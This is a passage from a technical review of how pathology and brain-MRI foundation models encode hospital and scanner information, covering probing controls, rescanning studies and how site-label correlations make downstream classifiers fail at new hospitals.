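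On Camelyon, the median margin ranged from −0.44 for Hibou-L to 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH, a model trained on images paired with text. Thirteen of the 20 models had positive medians. UNI and Virchow2 now look quite different:

| Measure | Data | UNI | Virchow2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site accuracy, linear probe | Five TCGA sites | 95.6% | 95.7% |
| Robustness index, 2025 version | Five TCGA sites | 0.88 | 1.2 |
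| Site accuracy, k-NN | Camelyon | 99.9% | 95.7% |
| Robustness index, PathoROB version | Camelyon | 0.108 | 0.806 |
| Median CRoMa | Camelyon | −0.03 | 0.20 |

The two measures in the last rows lead to different conclusions about how strongly hospital affects UNI's features. An index of 0.108 suggests that hospital has much more influence than tissue, but it is based on the 9.6% of patches that had an informative neighbour. The median margin covers every patch and is close to zero, so hospital and tissue have nearly equal influence for a typical patch.

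CRoMa calculates a margin for each patch, so it can also reveal problems that an average hides. CONCH and Virchow2 have the same median margin, but the margin is zero or negative for 22.5% of patches with CONCH and 12.9% with Virchow2. For Hibou-L the figure is 99.3%. In every model, on all three datasets, the lowest tenth of patch margins had a negative average, so even the best models place some patches closer to a different type of tissue from the same hospital than to the same type of tissue from elsewhere.

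For ranking models, though, CRoMa adds little to a much simpler test. On Camelyon, a k-NN classifier's accuracy at predicting the hospital had a rank correlation of −0.94 with the median margin and −0.95 with the PathoROB index. A researcher who already has the feature vectors could therefore learn much about the geometry by running a k-NN site classifier alongside the linear probe.

The choice of dataset affects the size of the margins more than the ranking of the models. Medians ran from −0.01 to 0.40 on TCGA 4×4 and from 0.11 to 0.58 on Tolkach-ESCA, while the rank correlations between datasets were 0.88 to 0.92. The same models had lower margins on Camelyon than on the other two datasets. Models with higher medians also lost less accuracy when Grisi and colleagues trained tumour or tissue classifiers on data that linked class to hospital. The rank correlations for this relationship were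 0.88 to 0.93 on test patches from the training hospitals.

Combining patches into a single vector for the whole slide does not remove site information. Grisi and colleagues tested four models that do this on 1,000 prostate biopsies from two hospitals, with equal numbers of benign and cancerous slides from each. A k-NN classifier identified the hospital correctly at least 98.7% of the time for all four. Only PRISM had a positive median margin (0.26), and GigaPath's slide-level model had the lowest (−0.41).

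### Do better models encode site more strongly?

Kömen and colleagues noticed that newer models, which had more training data and did better on diagnostic tasks, generally gave higher site accuracies. They took this as a sign of a trade-off between performance and susceptibility to site differences. The same pattern seems to hold in De Jong and colleagues' table, where the rank correlation between cancer-type accuracy and site accuracy is about 0.85 across the nine foundation models listed above.

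Both results have other possible explanations. The nine models in the 2024 study ranged from an 11-million-parameter network trained on 400,000 patches to GigaPath, so the trend may exist only because weak models capture less of everything. In de Jong and colleagues' experiment, a leak between folds would raise both accuracies for any model that encodes individual slides strongly. Phikon and Phikon-v2, the top two in the table, are plausibly such models, because 64% and 62% of a patch's 50 nearest neighbours came from its own slide in Ebbert and Della Corte's tests, compared with 55% for Virchow2.

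The 2026 results mostly suggest the opposite. BIFOLD reports that the most robust models in PathoROB were larger ones trained on more diverse data, and those that combined images with text. Ebbert and Della Corte cite a rank correlation of 0.692 from the preprint between the amount of training data and robustness. In Grisi and colleagues' k-NN results, models with higher tissue accuracy tended to have lower site accuracy. The rank correlation between the two across the 20 models works out at about −0.4 on Camelyon, −0.2 on TCGA 4×4 and −0.7 on Tolkach-ESCA.

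This does not directly contradict Kömen and colleagues, who based their claim mainly on linear probes. A better model could encode more site information in total while giving it less influence over distances. Virchow2 fits that description, since its linear probe is as accurate as UNI's and its margin is much better. DINOv2-B, a network trained on everyday photographs, also gives the older claim some support. Its k-NN site accuracy on Camelyon was lower than that of any of the 20 pathology models, and so was its tumour accuracy.

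Among pathology models, however, neither size nor training data reliably predicts the strength of the site signal. Virchow was trained on 1.5 million slides, far more than UNI or GigaPath, yet it had the lowest site accuracy of the three in all four organs that Lin and colleagues tested. A small network that they trained on TCGA patches without labels had higher site accuracy than all three, at 79.3% on lung and 88.0% on kidney. When they trained the same architecture to predict cancer type instead, site accuracy fell to 68.4% and 80.9%. Larger versions of a model can also do worse. On Camelyon, Hibou-L had a median margin of −0.44, compared with −0.09 for the smaller Hibou-B.

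A pathology model can apparently tolerate distorted images and still arrange its feature space largely by hospital. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) tested twelve pathology models with 11 kinds of distortion, including noise, blur and altered stain, and measured how well linear classifiers on the frozen features still worked. Robustness correlated weakly with parameter count (0.15 to 0.55), and the gains levelled off beyond 300 to 600 million parameters. Phikon-v2 was among the most robust models in this test, but near the bottom on all three of Grisi and colleagues' datasets.

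Strong site signals do not appear to be necessary for good features, because reducing the signals seems to do the features little damage. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* reports that fine-tuning raised the average PathoROB index of every model tested, by 0.048 to 0.366, with comparatively small changes in how well neighbouring patches predicted the biological class.

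## Whether the site signal comes from pretraining, the images or the patients

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's site signal, but this does not show where the signal came from. Rahbar lists three reasons why a probe might score well. Pretraining may have taught the model to represent site, the architecture may preserve site differences even without training, or the differences may already be obvious in the images. Images can differ between sites because of the equipment or the patients. A single accuracy figure cannot distinguish between these explanations, so researchers need further experiments, several of which take almost no extra work.

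### Total and usable information

By the data processing inequality, a frozen model's features cannot contain more information about the site than the images do. Pretraining can only affect how much of that information the features keep and how easy it is to extract.

The probe's loss on held-out patients puts a lower limit on how much remains. Let *S* be the site, *Z* the feature vector and *q*(*S*|*Z*) the probability that the probe gives to the true site. Even an ideal classifier is left with some uncertainty, *H*(*S*|*Z*), and no probe's average loss can be lower than that. Subtracting both from *H*(*S*), the uncertainty about site before seeing any features, gives

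$$I(S;Z) = H(S) - H(S|Z) \;\ge\; H(S) - \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(S|Z)\big].$$

With five equally common sites, *H*(*S*) is log<sub>2</sub> 5, or 2.32 bits. Suppose the held-out cross-entropy is 0.4 bits, as it would be if the probe always gave the true site a probability of 76%. The features then hold at least 1.92 bits about site. Since the image cannot hold more than 2.32 bits, the model has kept at least 83% of the site information in the image. Most software reports the loss in natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.

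The limit can be much too low if the probe is overconfident. For example, a probe might be right 95% of the time, with 99% confidence, but give the true site a probability of 0.01% when it is wrong. Its loss would be 0.68 bits, which lowers the limit to 1.64 bits. The loss is also a rough estimate, because there are only about 63 test patients.

According to *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), Pimentel and colleagues (2020) argued that a sufficiently powerful probe can recover any property computable from the input, so its accuracy means little without a baseline. A high site score from such a probe would mostly show that site can be computed from the images. Belinkov reports that Pimentel and colleagues proposed comparing the information in the features with the information left after applying a fixed function to them.

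A different answer is to limit the classifier and measure what it can extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the usable information for a family of classifiers $\mathcal{V}$ as

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z \to S) = H_{\mathcal V}(S|\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(S|Z).$$

The first term is the lowest average loss that a classifier in the family can reach without the features, and the second is the lowest it can reach with them. If the family contains every possible classifier, the difference between the two terms is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear classifiers, the 1.92 bits above is an estimate of the usable information and a lower limit on the total.

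Processing can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which in principle contains everything in the original text but is useless to a reader who can't break the code. Decrypting the message adds no information in the ordinary sense, but it makes much more of the information usable.

Something similar can happen to a site signature. Suppose that, measured from the average grey, each pixel is +1 or −1 with equal chance at one hospital, and +3 or −3 at another. Every weighted sum of the pixels then averages zero at both hospitals, so a linear probe on the raw pixels finds little. But if a network replaces the negative values with zero, the pixel averages become 0.5 and 1.5, and a linear probe can tell the hospitals apart. This step requires no training, which may help explain why Alain and Bengio's untrained layers improved their probe.

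The question about pretraining is therefore whether it increased the site information that a linear probe can use. Running the same probe on the raw image, an untrained copy of the model and the pretrained model would test this. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also describes a conditional version of the measure, which counts only what the features add beyond some other variable. If that variable were a simple summary of the pixels, the measure would give the site information that the classifier could not have got without the model.

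### Brain MRI: an untrained model and a shrunken image

Rahbar ran these comparisons on three versions of SwinUNETR, a network for three-dimensional scans. One was pretrained on about 41,000 unlabelled brain scans from UK Biobank, one came pretrained on CT scans, and one had random weights. The test scans came from ABIDE-I (546 people at six sites) and ABIDE-II (six other sites), two collections assembled for autism research. At five depths in each network, Rahbar averaged the output over the scan to get one vector per person, then trained linear probes to predict site, sex and autism diagnosis, and a linear regression to predict age.

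The table gives the site scores at the last stage, corrected for chance so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Input to the probe | ABIDE-I | ABIDE-II |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-pretrained model | 0.948 | 0.87 |
| CT-pretrained model | 0.926 | 0.79 |
| Untrained model | 0.956 | 0.88 |
| Image shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels | 0.95 | Not reported |

The untrained model did at least as well as the pretrained ones. Across 200 matched splits, it scored an average of 0.007 higher than one and 0.018 higher than the other, and an equivalence test put all three within 0.05 of one another. These tests describe variation between splits and cannot show how other pretrained models would compare, since Rahbar had only two, both with the same architecture.

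The result held across different sets of random weights. Rahbar built untrained versions of SwinUNETR, a vision transformer and a ResNet, with three random seeds each, and tested them on 331 of the ABIDE-I participants. Site scores at the last stage averaged 0.973 for SwinUNETR, 0.916 for the vision transformer and 0.987 for the ResNet. Individual scores ranged from 0.875 to 1, but each is imprecise because it came from a single split.

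The shrunken image is the more striking control because it involves no network. Each of its 1,728 voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, covers a cube about 14 millimetres wide, too coarse to show much anatomy. A linear probe on these values scored 0.95 for site but 0.33 for sex, and the regression explained 7% of the variation in age. The site score also comes from one split of the 331 people, so its difference from the models' scores is not meaningful.

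Rahbar's light preprocessing may have made site unusually easy to identify. It left the skull in place, did not correct uneven brightness and did not align the heads to a common template. The position of the head in the frame could therefore be a clue to the site. More thorough preprocessing might remove some of these clues and make the raw image a weaker predictor of site.

The untrained copy's site score rose with depth from 0.68 to 0.96, as large a rise as in the brain-pretrained model. The rise alone therefore doesn't show that training built up a representation of site layer by layer.

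Scores near the maximum leave little room for models to differ, so the middle layers are worth checking too. At the second stage on ABIDE-I, the CT-pretrained model scored 0.91 and the untrained one 0.85, a gap slightly larger than the usual variation between splits. On ABIDE-II, the gap was only 0.02. Pretraining may therefore make site a little easier to extract at some depths, and Rahbar does not claim that it never adds usable site information.

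Comparing pretrained and untrained models is a more convincing control if it can also reveal a benefit from pretraining. Rahbar looked for one by comparing how well the models predicted sex, age or diagnosis at each depth, which made 30 comparisons. Averaged over 50 splits, a pretrained model led by at least 0.05 in one comparison and the untrained model did in nine. On a single split, pretraining had appeared to help in five. Since no advantage from pretraining held up, the experiment cannot show that the control would detect a real one. Rahbar acknowledges this but points out that the site result does not depend on the control, because the probe detected site directly from the raw image.

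### Functional scans and the choice of baseline

Random layers do not always preserve information about site and age. Rahbar repeated the test on functional MRI, which records brain activity over time, using a table of correlations between brain regions as the raw input. The probe scored 0.81 for site on the table itself, 0.65 after one random layer and 0.36 after five. The share of age variation that it explained fell from 51% to almost nothing. Adding layers therefore had the opposite effect to that in the structural scans, and a control from one type of model or data cannot stand in for another. Rahbar did not test a pretrained model on the functional scans.

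Tao and colleagues did test pretrained functional-MRI models, BrainLM and SwiFT, but without an untrained copy of either. For comparison they used a hand-made set of features, again the correlations between regions. They reduced every set of features to 20 principal components and trained classifiers to predict the site. These are the accuracies for logistic regression:

| Dataset | Sites | Correlations | BrainLM | SwiFT |
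|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBIRN (schizophrenia) | 7 | 34% | 55% | 44% |
| ADHD-200 | 9 | 74% | 94% | 89% |
| ABIDE I | 17 | 67% | 84% | 89% |

Site also dominated the distances between people in BrainLM's features. On FBIRN, a statistic that compares variation between groups with variation within them was 717 for site and 0.15 for diagnosis. For the correlations, it was 1.7 for site and 12.5 for diagnosis.

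Tao and colleagues conclude that the models amplify site signatures. The baseline makes this hard to judge, because calculating correlations discards information. If one scanner records every signal at twice the strength, the correlations stay the same, so a classifier trained on them cannot use that difference between sites. The models may simply have kept information that the correlations discard. Probing an untrained BrainLM on the same people would help to show whether the models amplify site signatures or only preserve them.

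FBIRN's sites followed a standard protocol designed to reduce differences between them, so its low scores are weak evidence that the signal comes from the scans themselves. But the dataset also has few people per site, which would lower the scores too.

### What pathology studies offer instead

Rahbar's result is for brain MRI and may not carry over to tissue slides. Kömen and colleagues compared only pretrained models, so their experiment does not show how well site could be predicted from an untrained network's features or from raw pixels.

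Dehkharghanian and colleagues could predict site from the features of DenseNet121, which was trained only on everyday photographs, so pretraining on pathology images is not necessary for a strong site signal. Accuracy was higher with KimiaNet's features, which suggests that pathology training can still make site easier to extract. However, DenseNet121 is only a partial substitute for an untrained network, because it had already learned to represent colour and texture from photographs.

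In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to a raw-pixel control. They extracted the colours of the two stains from image tiles and plotted them without a foundation model. The points grouped mostly by scanner, so colour alone can reveal at least this part of a site signature. Colour is probably not the only clue, because Kömen and colleagues' linear probes still identified the site on TCGA-LUSC-5 with more than 80% accuracy for most models after colour normalisation.

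Both missing controls would be easy to run. Shrinking each patch to 12 × 12 pixels in three colours gives 432 numbers, which a laptop could probe in seconds. Using an untrained copy of the model requires one more round of feature extraction. If a probe predicted the site as well from the shrunken patches as from the model's features, the site signal could not be credited to the model. A worse result from the shrunken patches would be harder to interpret, because the cause could be pretraining, the architecture or the loss of fine texture in shrinking.

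### Random labels and shuffled labels

A probe can also score highly by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the features of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. The tags have no pattern, so the probe can only succeed by learning them word by word. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

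| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beats the linear one by only 0.1 points on the real task but is far better at memorising, so its advantage is weak evidence about the features. Dropout, a common safeguard against overfitting, did not reliably help, but using far fewer hidden units did. Ranking by selectivity can also reverse a ranking by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was 5.4 points lower.

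The equivalent control task for a site probe gives each slide a random site label, much as Bussola and colleagues did with patients. Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe can beat chance on the control task only for words that also occur in the training data. With a split by patient, no test slide occurs in the training data, so accuracy on random labels will be close to chance however much the probe has memorised. Subtracting it from the site accuracy therefore adds no information.

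To measure memorisation, the researcher has to hold out some patches from the training slides and score the probe on both tasks using those patches. Suppose the probe identifies the slide 85% of the time and otherwise picks one of five labels at random. It will get 88% of the random labels right. If it gets 97% of the true site labels right on the same patches, its selectivity is only 9 points, and most of its success on the training slides could come from identifying them. That would not cast doubt on a high score for new patients. The control is more useful for choosing between a linear and a nonlinear probe, or for detecting a leak in data that someone else has split.

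Shuffled labels test whether the score could be luck. The researcher shuffles the site labels among patients, trains a new probe, scores it on the held-out patients, and repeats this many times. If *b* out of *B* shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, the *p*-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}.$$

With 63 test patients, five equally common sites and one prediction per patient, most scores from shuffled labels would fall between 10% and 30%. The shuffling test is hardly necessary for a real score of 90%. It matters more for weak signals, such as a score of 32% from a model that is supposed to have lost its site information.

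The probe has to be retrained after each shuffle. Braun, who studies whether language models have seen test questions during training, compared this procedure with a bootstrap that keeps the original probe. In simulations with no real difference, the bootstrap gave false positives up to 9% of the time, compared with 2% for the shuffles. Corrections estimated from the data also add uncertainty. One of Braun's results went from *p* = 0.0075 to *p* = 0.0745 after accounting for the uncertainty in a correction that the shuffles had held fixed. Adjusting features for age before testing for site could cause the same problem.

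A significant result does not show where the signal came from. Differences in scanners, stains or patient populations can each make the real labels easier to predict than shuffled ones, whether or not the model has been trained. Shuffling labels only among patients with the same diagnosis narrows the possible sources slightly, because diagnosis then helps the probe predict the shuffled labels as much as the real ones.

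### Separating equipment from patients

The easiest way to examine how much the patients contribute to the site signal is to adjust for what the hospital recorded about them. Adjusting for age, sex and diagnosis hardly lowered Rahbar's site scores. The largest drop was in the untrained model, from 0.98 to 0.93 on a single split. Tao and colleagues adjusted for age and gender, and the clusters of people from the same site barely changed.

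Adjustment does not rule out other differences between patients. Rahbar mentions head movement during the scan, which no one had recorded. In pathology, disease stage or earlier treatment could matter in the same way. Adjustment can also remove too much. If one site scans mostly children, subtracting the effect of age will also remove some of that site's scanner signature, so the fall in the score may exaggerate the patients' role. Probing within a single diagnosis avoids this problem for diagnosis but leaves every other patient difference in place.

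A simple model shows why ordinary multi-site data cannot settle the matter. Write the features of patient *p* at site *s* as

$$z_{p,s} = u_p + a_s + e_{p,s},$$

where *u* is the patient's contribution, *a* the site's equipment and *e* random noise. If every patient appears at only one site, adding a constant to *u* for all of a site's patients and subtracting it from *a* leaves the data unchanged. No analysis can then tell an unusual scanner from an unusual group of patients without further assumptions. But if the same slide goes through two scanners, *s* and *t*, the patient's contribution cancels:

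$$z_{p,s} - z_{p,t} = a_s - a_t + \text{noise}.$$

Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*. They took 384 breast cancer slides, one per patient, from a single Stockholm hospital and scanned each on five machines, so all the differences between the five versions of a slide come from scanning. They also switched off their usual filter for blurry patches, because for some slides it would have discarded different amounts of tissue depending on the scanner.

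One study tested 13 pathology models and a ResNet trained on photographs. For each slide, it took the average feature vector from one scanner and checked whether the nearest of the 384 vectors from another scanner came from the same slide. It also compared different patients on the same scanner, since a model that gave every slide nearly the same vector would look robust without being useful. In most models, the features varied markedly with the scanner, and no model was reliably robust. Model size, amount of training data and release date did not explain the differences between models, though those trained on images paired with text seemed to have an advantage.

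Thiringer and colleagues measured distances and did not train a scanner probe, but their data would suit one well. A researcher would keep all five scans of each slide on the same side of the train-test split. Every patient would then appear equally often under each scanner label, so a probe that detected only patient differences would score 20%. Two of the machines are the same Hamamatsu model and produce images that look identical, so a probe that classified the other three perfectly but could not separate these two would score 80%. A higher score would mean it could distinguish individual machines.

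Each scanner may add its own roughly constant vector to the features of every patch. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) plots features from H-optimus-0 for slides with the same staining protocol on different scanners, and the clouds of points keep a similar shape but mostly shift. A linear probe can easily detect such a shift. However, the plots show only the directions with the most variation, so there could be more complicated differences in other directions.

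The same paper has evidence that a trained model can become less sensitive to the scanner from layer to layer. It measured how well features from successive layers matched a patch to the same tissue on another scanner. Before fine-tuning, matching became reliable only in the last few layers, where it scored 0.91 out of 1. Fine-tuning raised this to about 0.99 and made comparable matching possible roughly eight layers earlier. A probe might still find the scanner despite better matching, since a small but consistent shift in the features would be enough.

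Rescanning varies only the scanner, but Chai and colleagues also varied the staining. They chose one case of each of 14 soft-tissue tumour types, cut neighbouring sections from its tissue block and sent one section to each of 30 British hospitals for routine staining. They then scanned the returned slides on three scanners. In a two-dimensional plot of features from UNI-v2, each tumour type formed a cluster that split into three by scanner. Features from TITAN, which produces one vector per slide, showed little separation by scanner. Neither model's features grouped visibly by staining laboratory.

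This seems to conflict with the PLISM results, in which a change of stain disturbed the features more than a change of scanner, but PLISM's 13 staining protocols may differ more than routine staining at 30 hospitals does. A plot is also a poor test for a subtle signature shared among 30 laboratories, and Chai and colleagues did not train a probe to detect one. Each tumour type came from one patient, so the models could have produced the tumour-type clusters by recognising the individual tissue block.

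For brain scans, the equivalent is to scan the same people at several sites. Rahbar describes a 2019 study in which Yamashita and colleagues did this to separate differences in equipment from differences in recruitment. Both were comparable in size to the effects of the psychiatric disorders under study. Equipment alone would therefore not fully explain site differences in such data, even though adjusting for a few recorded variables hardly changed Rahbar's scores.

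The table lists the controls roughly in order of cost.

| Control | Explanation it can exclude | Result that excludes it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle site labels among patients and retrain | The score is luck | Shuffled scores stay well below the real one | Seconds of computing per shuffle |
| Give each slide a random label | The probe has only memorised slides | On unseen patches of training slides, random labels score far below true ones | Seconds of computing per repeat |
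| Probe the shrunken raw image | The signal depends on the model | The image scores as high as the features | Minutes on a laptop |
| Adjust for age, sex and diagnosis | Recorded patient differences produce the score | The score hardly falls | Patient records and little computing |
| Probe an untrained copy of the model | The signal depends on pretraining | The untrained copy scores as high | One more feature extraction |
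| Scan the same slides on several machines | Patients, staining or tissue processing produce the scanner signal | A probe still identifies the scanner | Access to the glass slides, scanner time and new extraction |
| Stain neighbouring sections in several laboratories | Patients or fixation produce the laboratory signal | A probe still identifies the laboratory | Cutting, shipping, staining, scanning and new extraction |
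| Scan the same people at several sites | Recruitment produces the site signal | A probe still identifies the site | Travel and repeated scans for every participant |

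## Whether a model's predictions depend on the site it encodes

A site signal, whether it comes from the scanner, the stain or the patients, can harm a patient only by changing a prediction. Such harm usually requires that the site correlates with the label in the downstream classifier's training data, that the classifier gives weight to the features that reveal the site, and that the correlation changes once hospitals use the tool. A site probe tests none of these conditions, so features with the same probe score can support either a harmless classifier or a dangerous one.

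### A two-feature example

Suppose a frozen model describes each patch with only two numbers. Let *y* be +1 for tumour and −1 for normal tissue, and let *t* be +1 for hospital A and −1 for hospital B, with both tissue types and both hospitals equally common. If *r* is the correlation between *y* and *t*, the two agree for a share (1 + *r*)/2 of the patches. At *r* = 2/3, for example, hospital A supplies 83% of the tumour patches and 17% of the normal ones. The two features are

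$$x_1 = y + \varepsilon, \qquad x_2 = t,$$

where ε is random noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The first feature is a blurred view of the disease and the second is a perfect record of the hospital.

A least-squares classifier chooses the weights that make $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ as close as possible to *y* on average. The variance of $x_1$ is 2 (1 from *y* and 1 from the noise), so the best weights satisfy

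$$2w_1 + r\,w_2 = 1, \qquad r\,w_1 + w_2 = r,$$

which gives

$$w_1 = \frac{1-r^2}{2-r^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{r}{2-r^2}.$$

The classifier predicts tumour when the weighted sum is positive. Now suppose that the link between hospital and disease is completely reversed in the test data, so that *t* = −*y*. The sum becomes $(w_1-w_2)\,y + w_1\varepsilon$, and the accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(1-\frac{w_2}{w_1}\right) = \Phi\!\left(1-\frac{r}{1-r^2}\right),$$

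where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. At *r* = 1 the classifier ignores the biology and gets every patch wrong.

| *r* in training | Weight on biology | Weight on site | Site probe | Accuracy, same link | Accuracy, no link | Accuracy, reversed link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 100% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 100% | 85% | 82% | 73% |
| 2/3 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 100% | 89% | 70% | 42% |
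| 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |

The site probe scores 100% in every row. A developer who runs the usual test, on held-out patients from the same two hospitals, would see the "same link" column, where accuracy rises as the classifier relies more on the hospital.

The "no link" column is more realistic than the extreme case of a full reversal. It applies, for instance, to a third hospital with a stain like hospital A's and equal numbers of tumour and normal patches. With *r* = 2/3 in training, the classifier would detect 99% of that hospital's tumour patches but also label 58% of its normal patches as tumour.

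The weight on site is exactly zero only when the training sample has no correlation. Even if the two hospitals treat identical mixes of patients, a training sample of 25 patients will typically have a correlation of about 0.2 in either direction, which gives site a weight of about 0.1.

### Reversing the link with real slides

Kömen and colleagues ran a very similar experiment on CAMELYON16. From their balanced pool of 28 slides, they built four training sets of 30,000 patches, half of them tumour. Radboud supplied 50%, 67%, 83% or 100% of the tumour patches, and Utrecht supplied the same share of the normal ones, so *r* was 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The test set stayed the same and reversed the link, with all the normal patches from Radboud and all the tumour patches from Utrecht. For each foundation model and training set, the team trained a linear classifier to tell tumour from normal tissue.

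Accuracy was above 90% with balanced training data. It dropped markedly at *r* = 2/3 and was below chance at *r* = 1, in some cases under 20%. Stain normalisation helped with the unbalanced training sets, but accuracy still fell below chance at *r* = 1.

At *r* = 1, the training labels fit "tumour" and "Radboud" equally well, so a classifier could fit them without learning the rule the researchers intended. The result shows that the hospital was easier to learn than the tumour. Early stopping could not correct this, because the slides used to choose the stopping point had the same link between hospital and label as the training slides.

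A shortage of training examples could explain part of the drop. The successive training sets contained three, two, one and no slides from each of the two groups in the test set, Radboud's normal tissue and Utrecht's tumours. This shortage could push accuracy down towards 50%, but a classifier that falls well below 50% must be using the hospital, or something closely tied to it. The exact percentages are uncertain because the 10,000 test patches came from only four slides.

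Newer models such as Virchow and UNI held up somewhat better at *r* = 1/3 and *r* = 2/3 than older ones such as Ciga, even though newer models generally had stronger site signals. Kömen and colleagues leave the reason open. The two-feature example suggests one. If the noise in the biological feature has a standard deviation of σ instead of 1, the accuracy under a reversed link is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(1-\frac{\sigma^2 r}{1-r^2}\Big)\right).$$

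Halving the noise raises the accuracy at *r* = 2/3 from 42% to 92%, while the site probe still scores 100%. A classifier relies less on the hospital when the disease signal is clearer. A newer model could therefore encode site more strongly and still support safer classifiers, as long as the link between hospital and disease in the training data is not complete.

### Errors that follow the medical centre

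Kömen and colleagues themselves created the link between hospital and label. De Jong and colleagues looked for the influence of the medical centre in data where centre and cancer type were only loosely related. They used a k-NN classifier because a researcher can trace each of its errors to particular training patches.

For every patch with a wrong prediction, one analysis measured how many of the neighbours with the wrongly predicted cancer type came from the patch's own centre. These neighbours are called same-centre confounders. The analysis covered only breast and colon cancer, the two types that all five centres had supplied, so a model insensitive to centre would give a share of about one in five. Every model had a higher share, and for Phikon-v2 the closest neighbours of the wrong type came from the same centre more than 95% of the time.

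A leak between folds cannot produce this pattern, because other patches from the same slide have the correct cancer type and so never count as confounders. But the measure covers only the errors, so a high share of same-centre confounders would matter little in a model that made very few errors.

Unlike k-NN, logistic regression can learn to ignore directions that encode the centre, so de Jong and colleagues checked whether the two methods fail on the same patches. They counted a k-NN error as centre-related if most of the neighbours came from the patch's own centre and had the wrong cancer type. Logistic regression made more errors on patches where k-NN made more of these errors.

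They take this as a sign that the centre affects logistic regression too, but the evidence is indirect. Some patches contain little tissue that could identify the cancer. Any classifier will tend to misclassify these patches, and their nearest neighbours will tend to share their stain because there is little else to match. The two methods could therefore misclassify the same patches even if the centre had no effect on logistic regression. A better test would be to change a patch's stain or scanner and check whether the prediction changes.

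### Probe scores and lost accuracy in blood-cell models

If a site probe measured the risk of harm, models with higher site scores should lose more accuracy at new sites. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) compared site scores with loss of accuracy. They trained linear classifiers to recognise five types of white blood cell from the features of 15 frozen models, using one public dataset for training and three others for testing. Macro-F1, the average F1 score across the five types, was 0.98 to 0.997 on held-out images from the training dataset and 34 to 72% lower on the other datasets.

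For 11 of the models, they also trained a linear probe to predict which of the four datasets an image came from. They call this label the scanner, but the datasets also differ in laboratory and patients. They took 79 images of each cell type from each dataset so that cell type would not predict the dataset.

| What the linear probe predicted | Accuracy across 11 models | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner, all cell types | 0.990–1.000 | 0.25 |
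| Scanner, within one cell type | 0.974–0.999 | 0.25 |
| Cell type | 0.782–0.971 | 0.20 |

The rank correlation between a model's scanner accuracy and its average loss on the other datasets was about −0.09, which is practically zero.

A further experiment suggests that the scanner information still affected predictions. The average features of four datasets differ along at most three directions. Sharma and Tapadiva removed those three directions from the features and retrained the cell classifier on the original training dataset. Macro-F1 on the other datasets rose by 0.063 on average, with no loss on the training dataset. The gain was 0.145 for DINOv2-S, a network trained on everyday photographs, but only 0.01 to 0.05 for the DinoBloom models, which specialise in blood cells.

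Sharma and Tapadiva conclude that the classifiers partly relied on scanner-related directions. This reliance was not a learned shortcut, because all the training images came from one dataset and the scanner label never varied. A classifier can depend on site even if site and label are unrelated in its training data, when a feature it uses for biology also shifts with the equipment. In the two-feature example, if a new scanner adds 1 to the biological feature $x_1$, a classifier that uses only this feature will detect 98% of tumour patches but recognise only 50% of normal ones, so its accuracy will fall from 84% to 74%.

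### Why a score near 100% cannot rank models

The correlation of −0.09 does not show that site encoding is irrelevant to lost accuracy, because the 11 scanner scores lie within one percentage point of one another. Each test used about 474 images, so the best and worst models differ by about five images. At an accuracy of 99.7%, sampling error alone is about 0.25 points per test.

Random error in a predictor weakens its correlation with anything else. If the true differences between models have variance $\sigma_T^2$ and the errors have variance $\sigma_E^2$, the ordinary correlation shrinks to

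$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}}.$$

When the two variances are equal, a true correlation of 0.8 shows up as 0.57. The estimate is also imprecise because it comes from only 11 models. A rough 95% interval around −0.09 runs from −0.65 to 0.54, so the relationship could be substantial in either direction.

More test images would reduce the error but not remove the ceiling. The two-feature example has no sampling error, yet its site probe cannot distinguish the safe classifier from the useless one.

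The CRoMa margin and k-NN site scores of Grisi and colleagues, which also measure site encoding, do not fail in this way. They vary more between models and are more useful for ranking them.

### How dependence can change while the features stay the same

For a linear classifier, a researcher can calculate the dependence on site directly. The classifier's score is $w\cdot z + b$, where *z* is the feature vector. If moving a patch from one site to another changes its features by an average of $\delta_{\text{site}}$, the score changes by $w\cdot\delta_{\text{site}}$. Comparing this with the average change between normal and tumour tissue gives

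$$D = \left|\frac{w\cdot\delta_{\text{site}}}{w\cdot\delta_{\text{tumour}}}\right|.$$

In the two-feature example, *D* is $w_2/w_1$ when each difference is measured with the other label held fixed. This gives 0, 0.375 and 1.2 for the first three rows of the table. When *D* exceeds 1, changing the hospital moves the average score more than changing the diagnosis does. A site probe learns its own weights and does not measure *w*, so it cannot be used to find *D*. With real patients, $\delta_{\text{site}}$ also includes any biological differences between the hospitals' patients, unless the same slides were scanned on both scanners.

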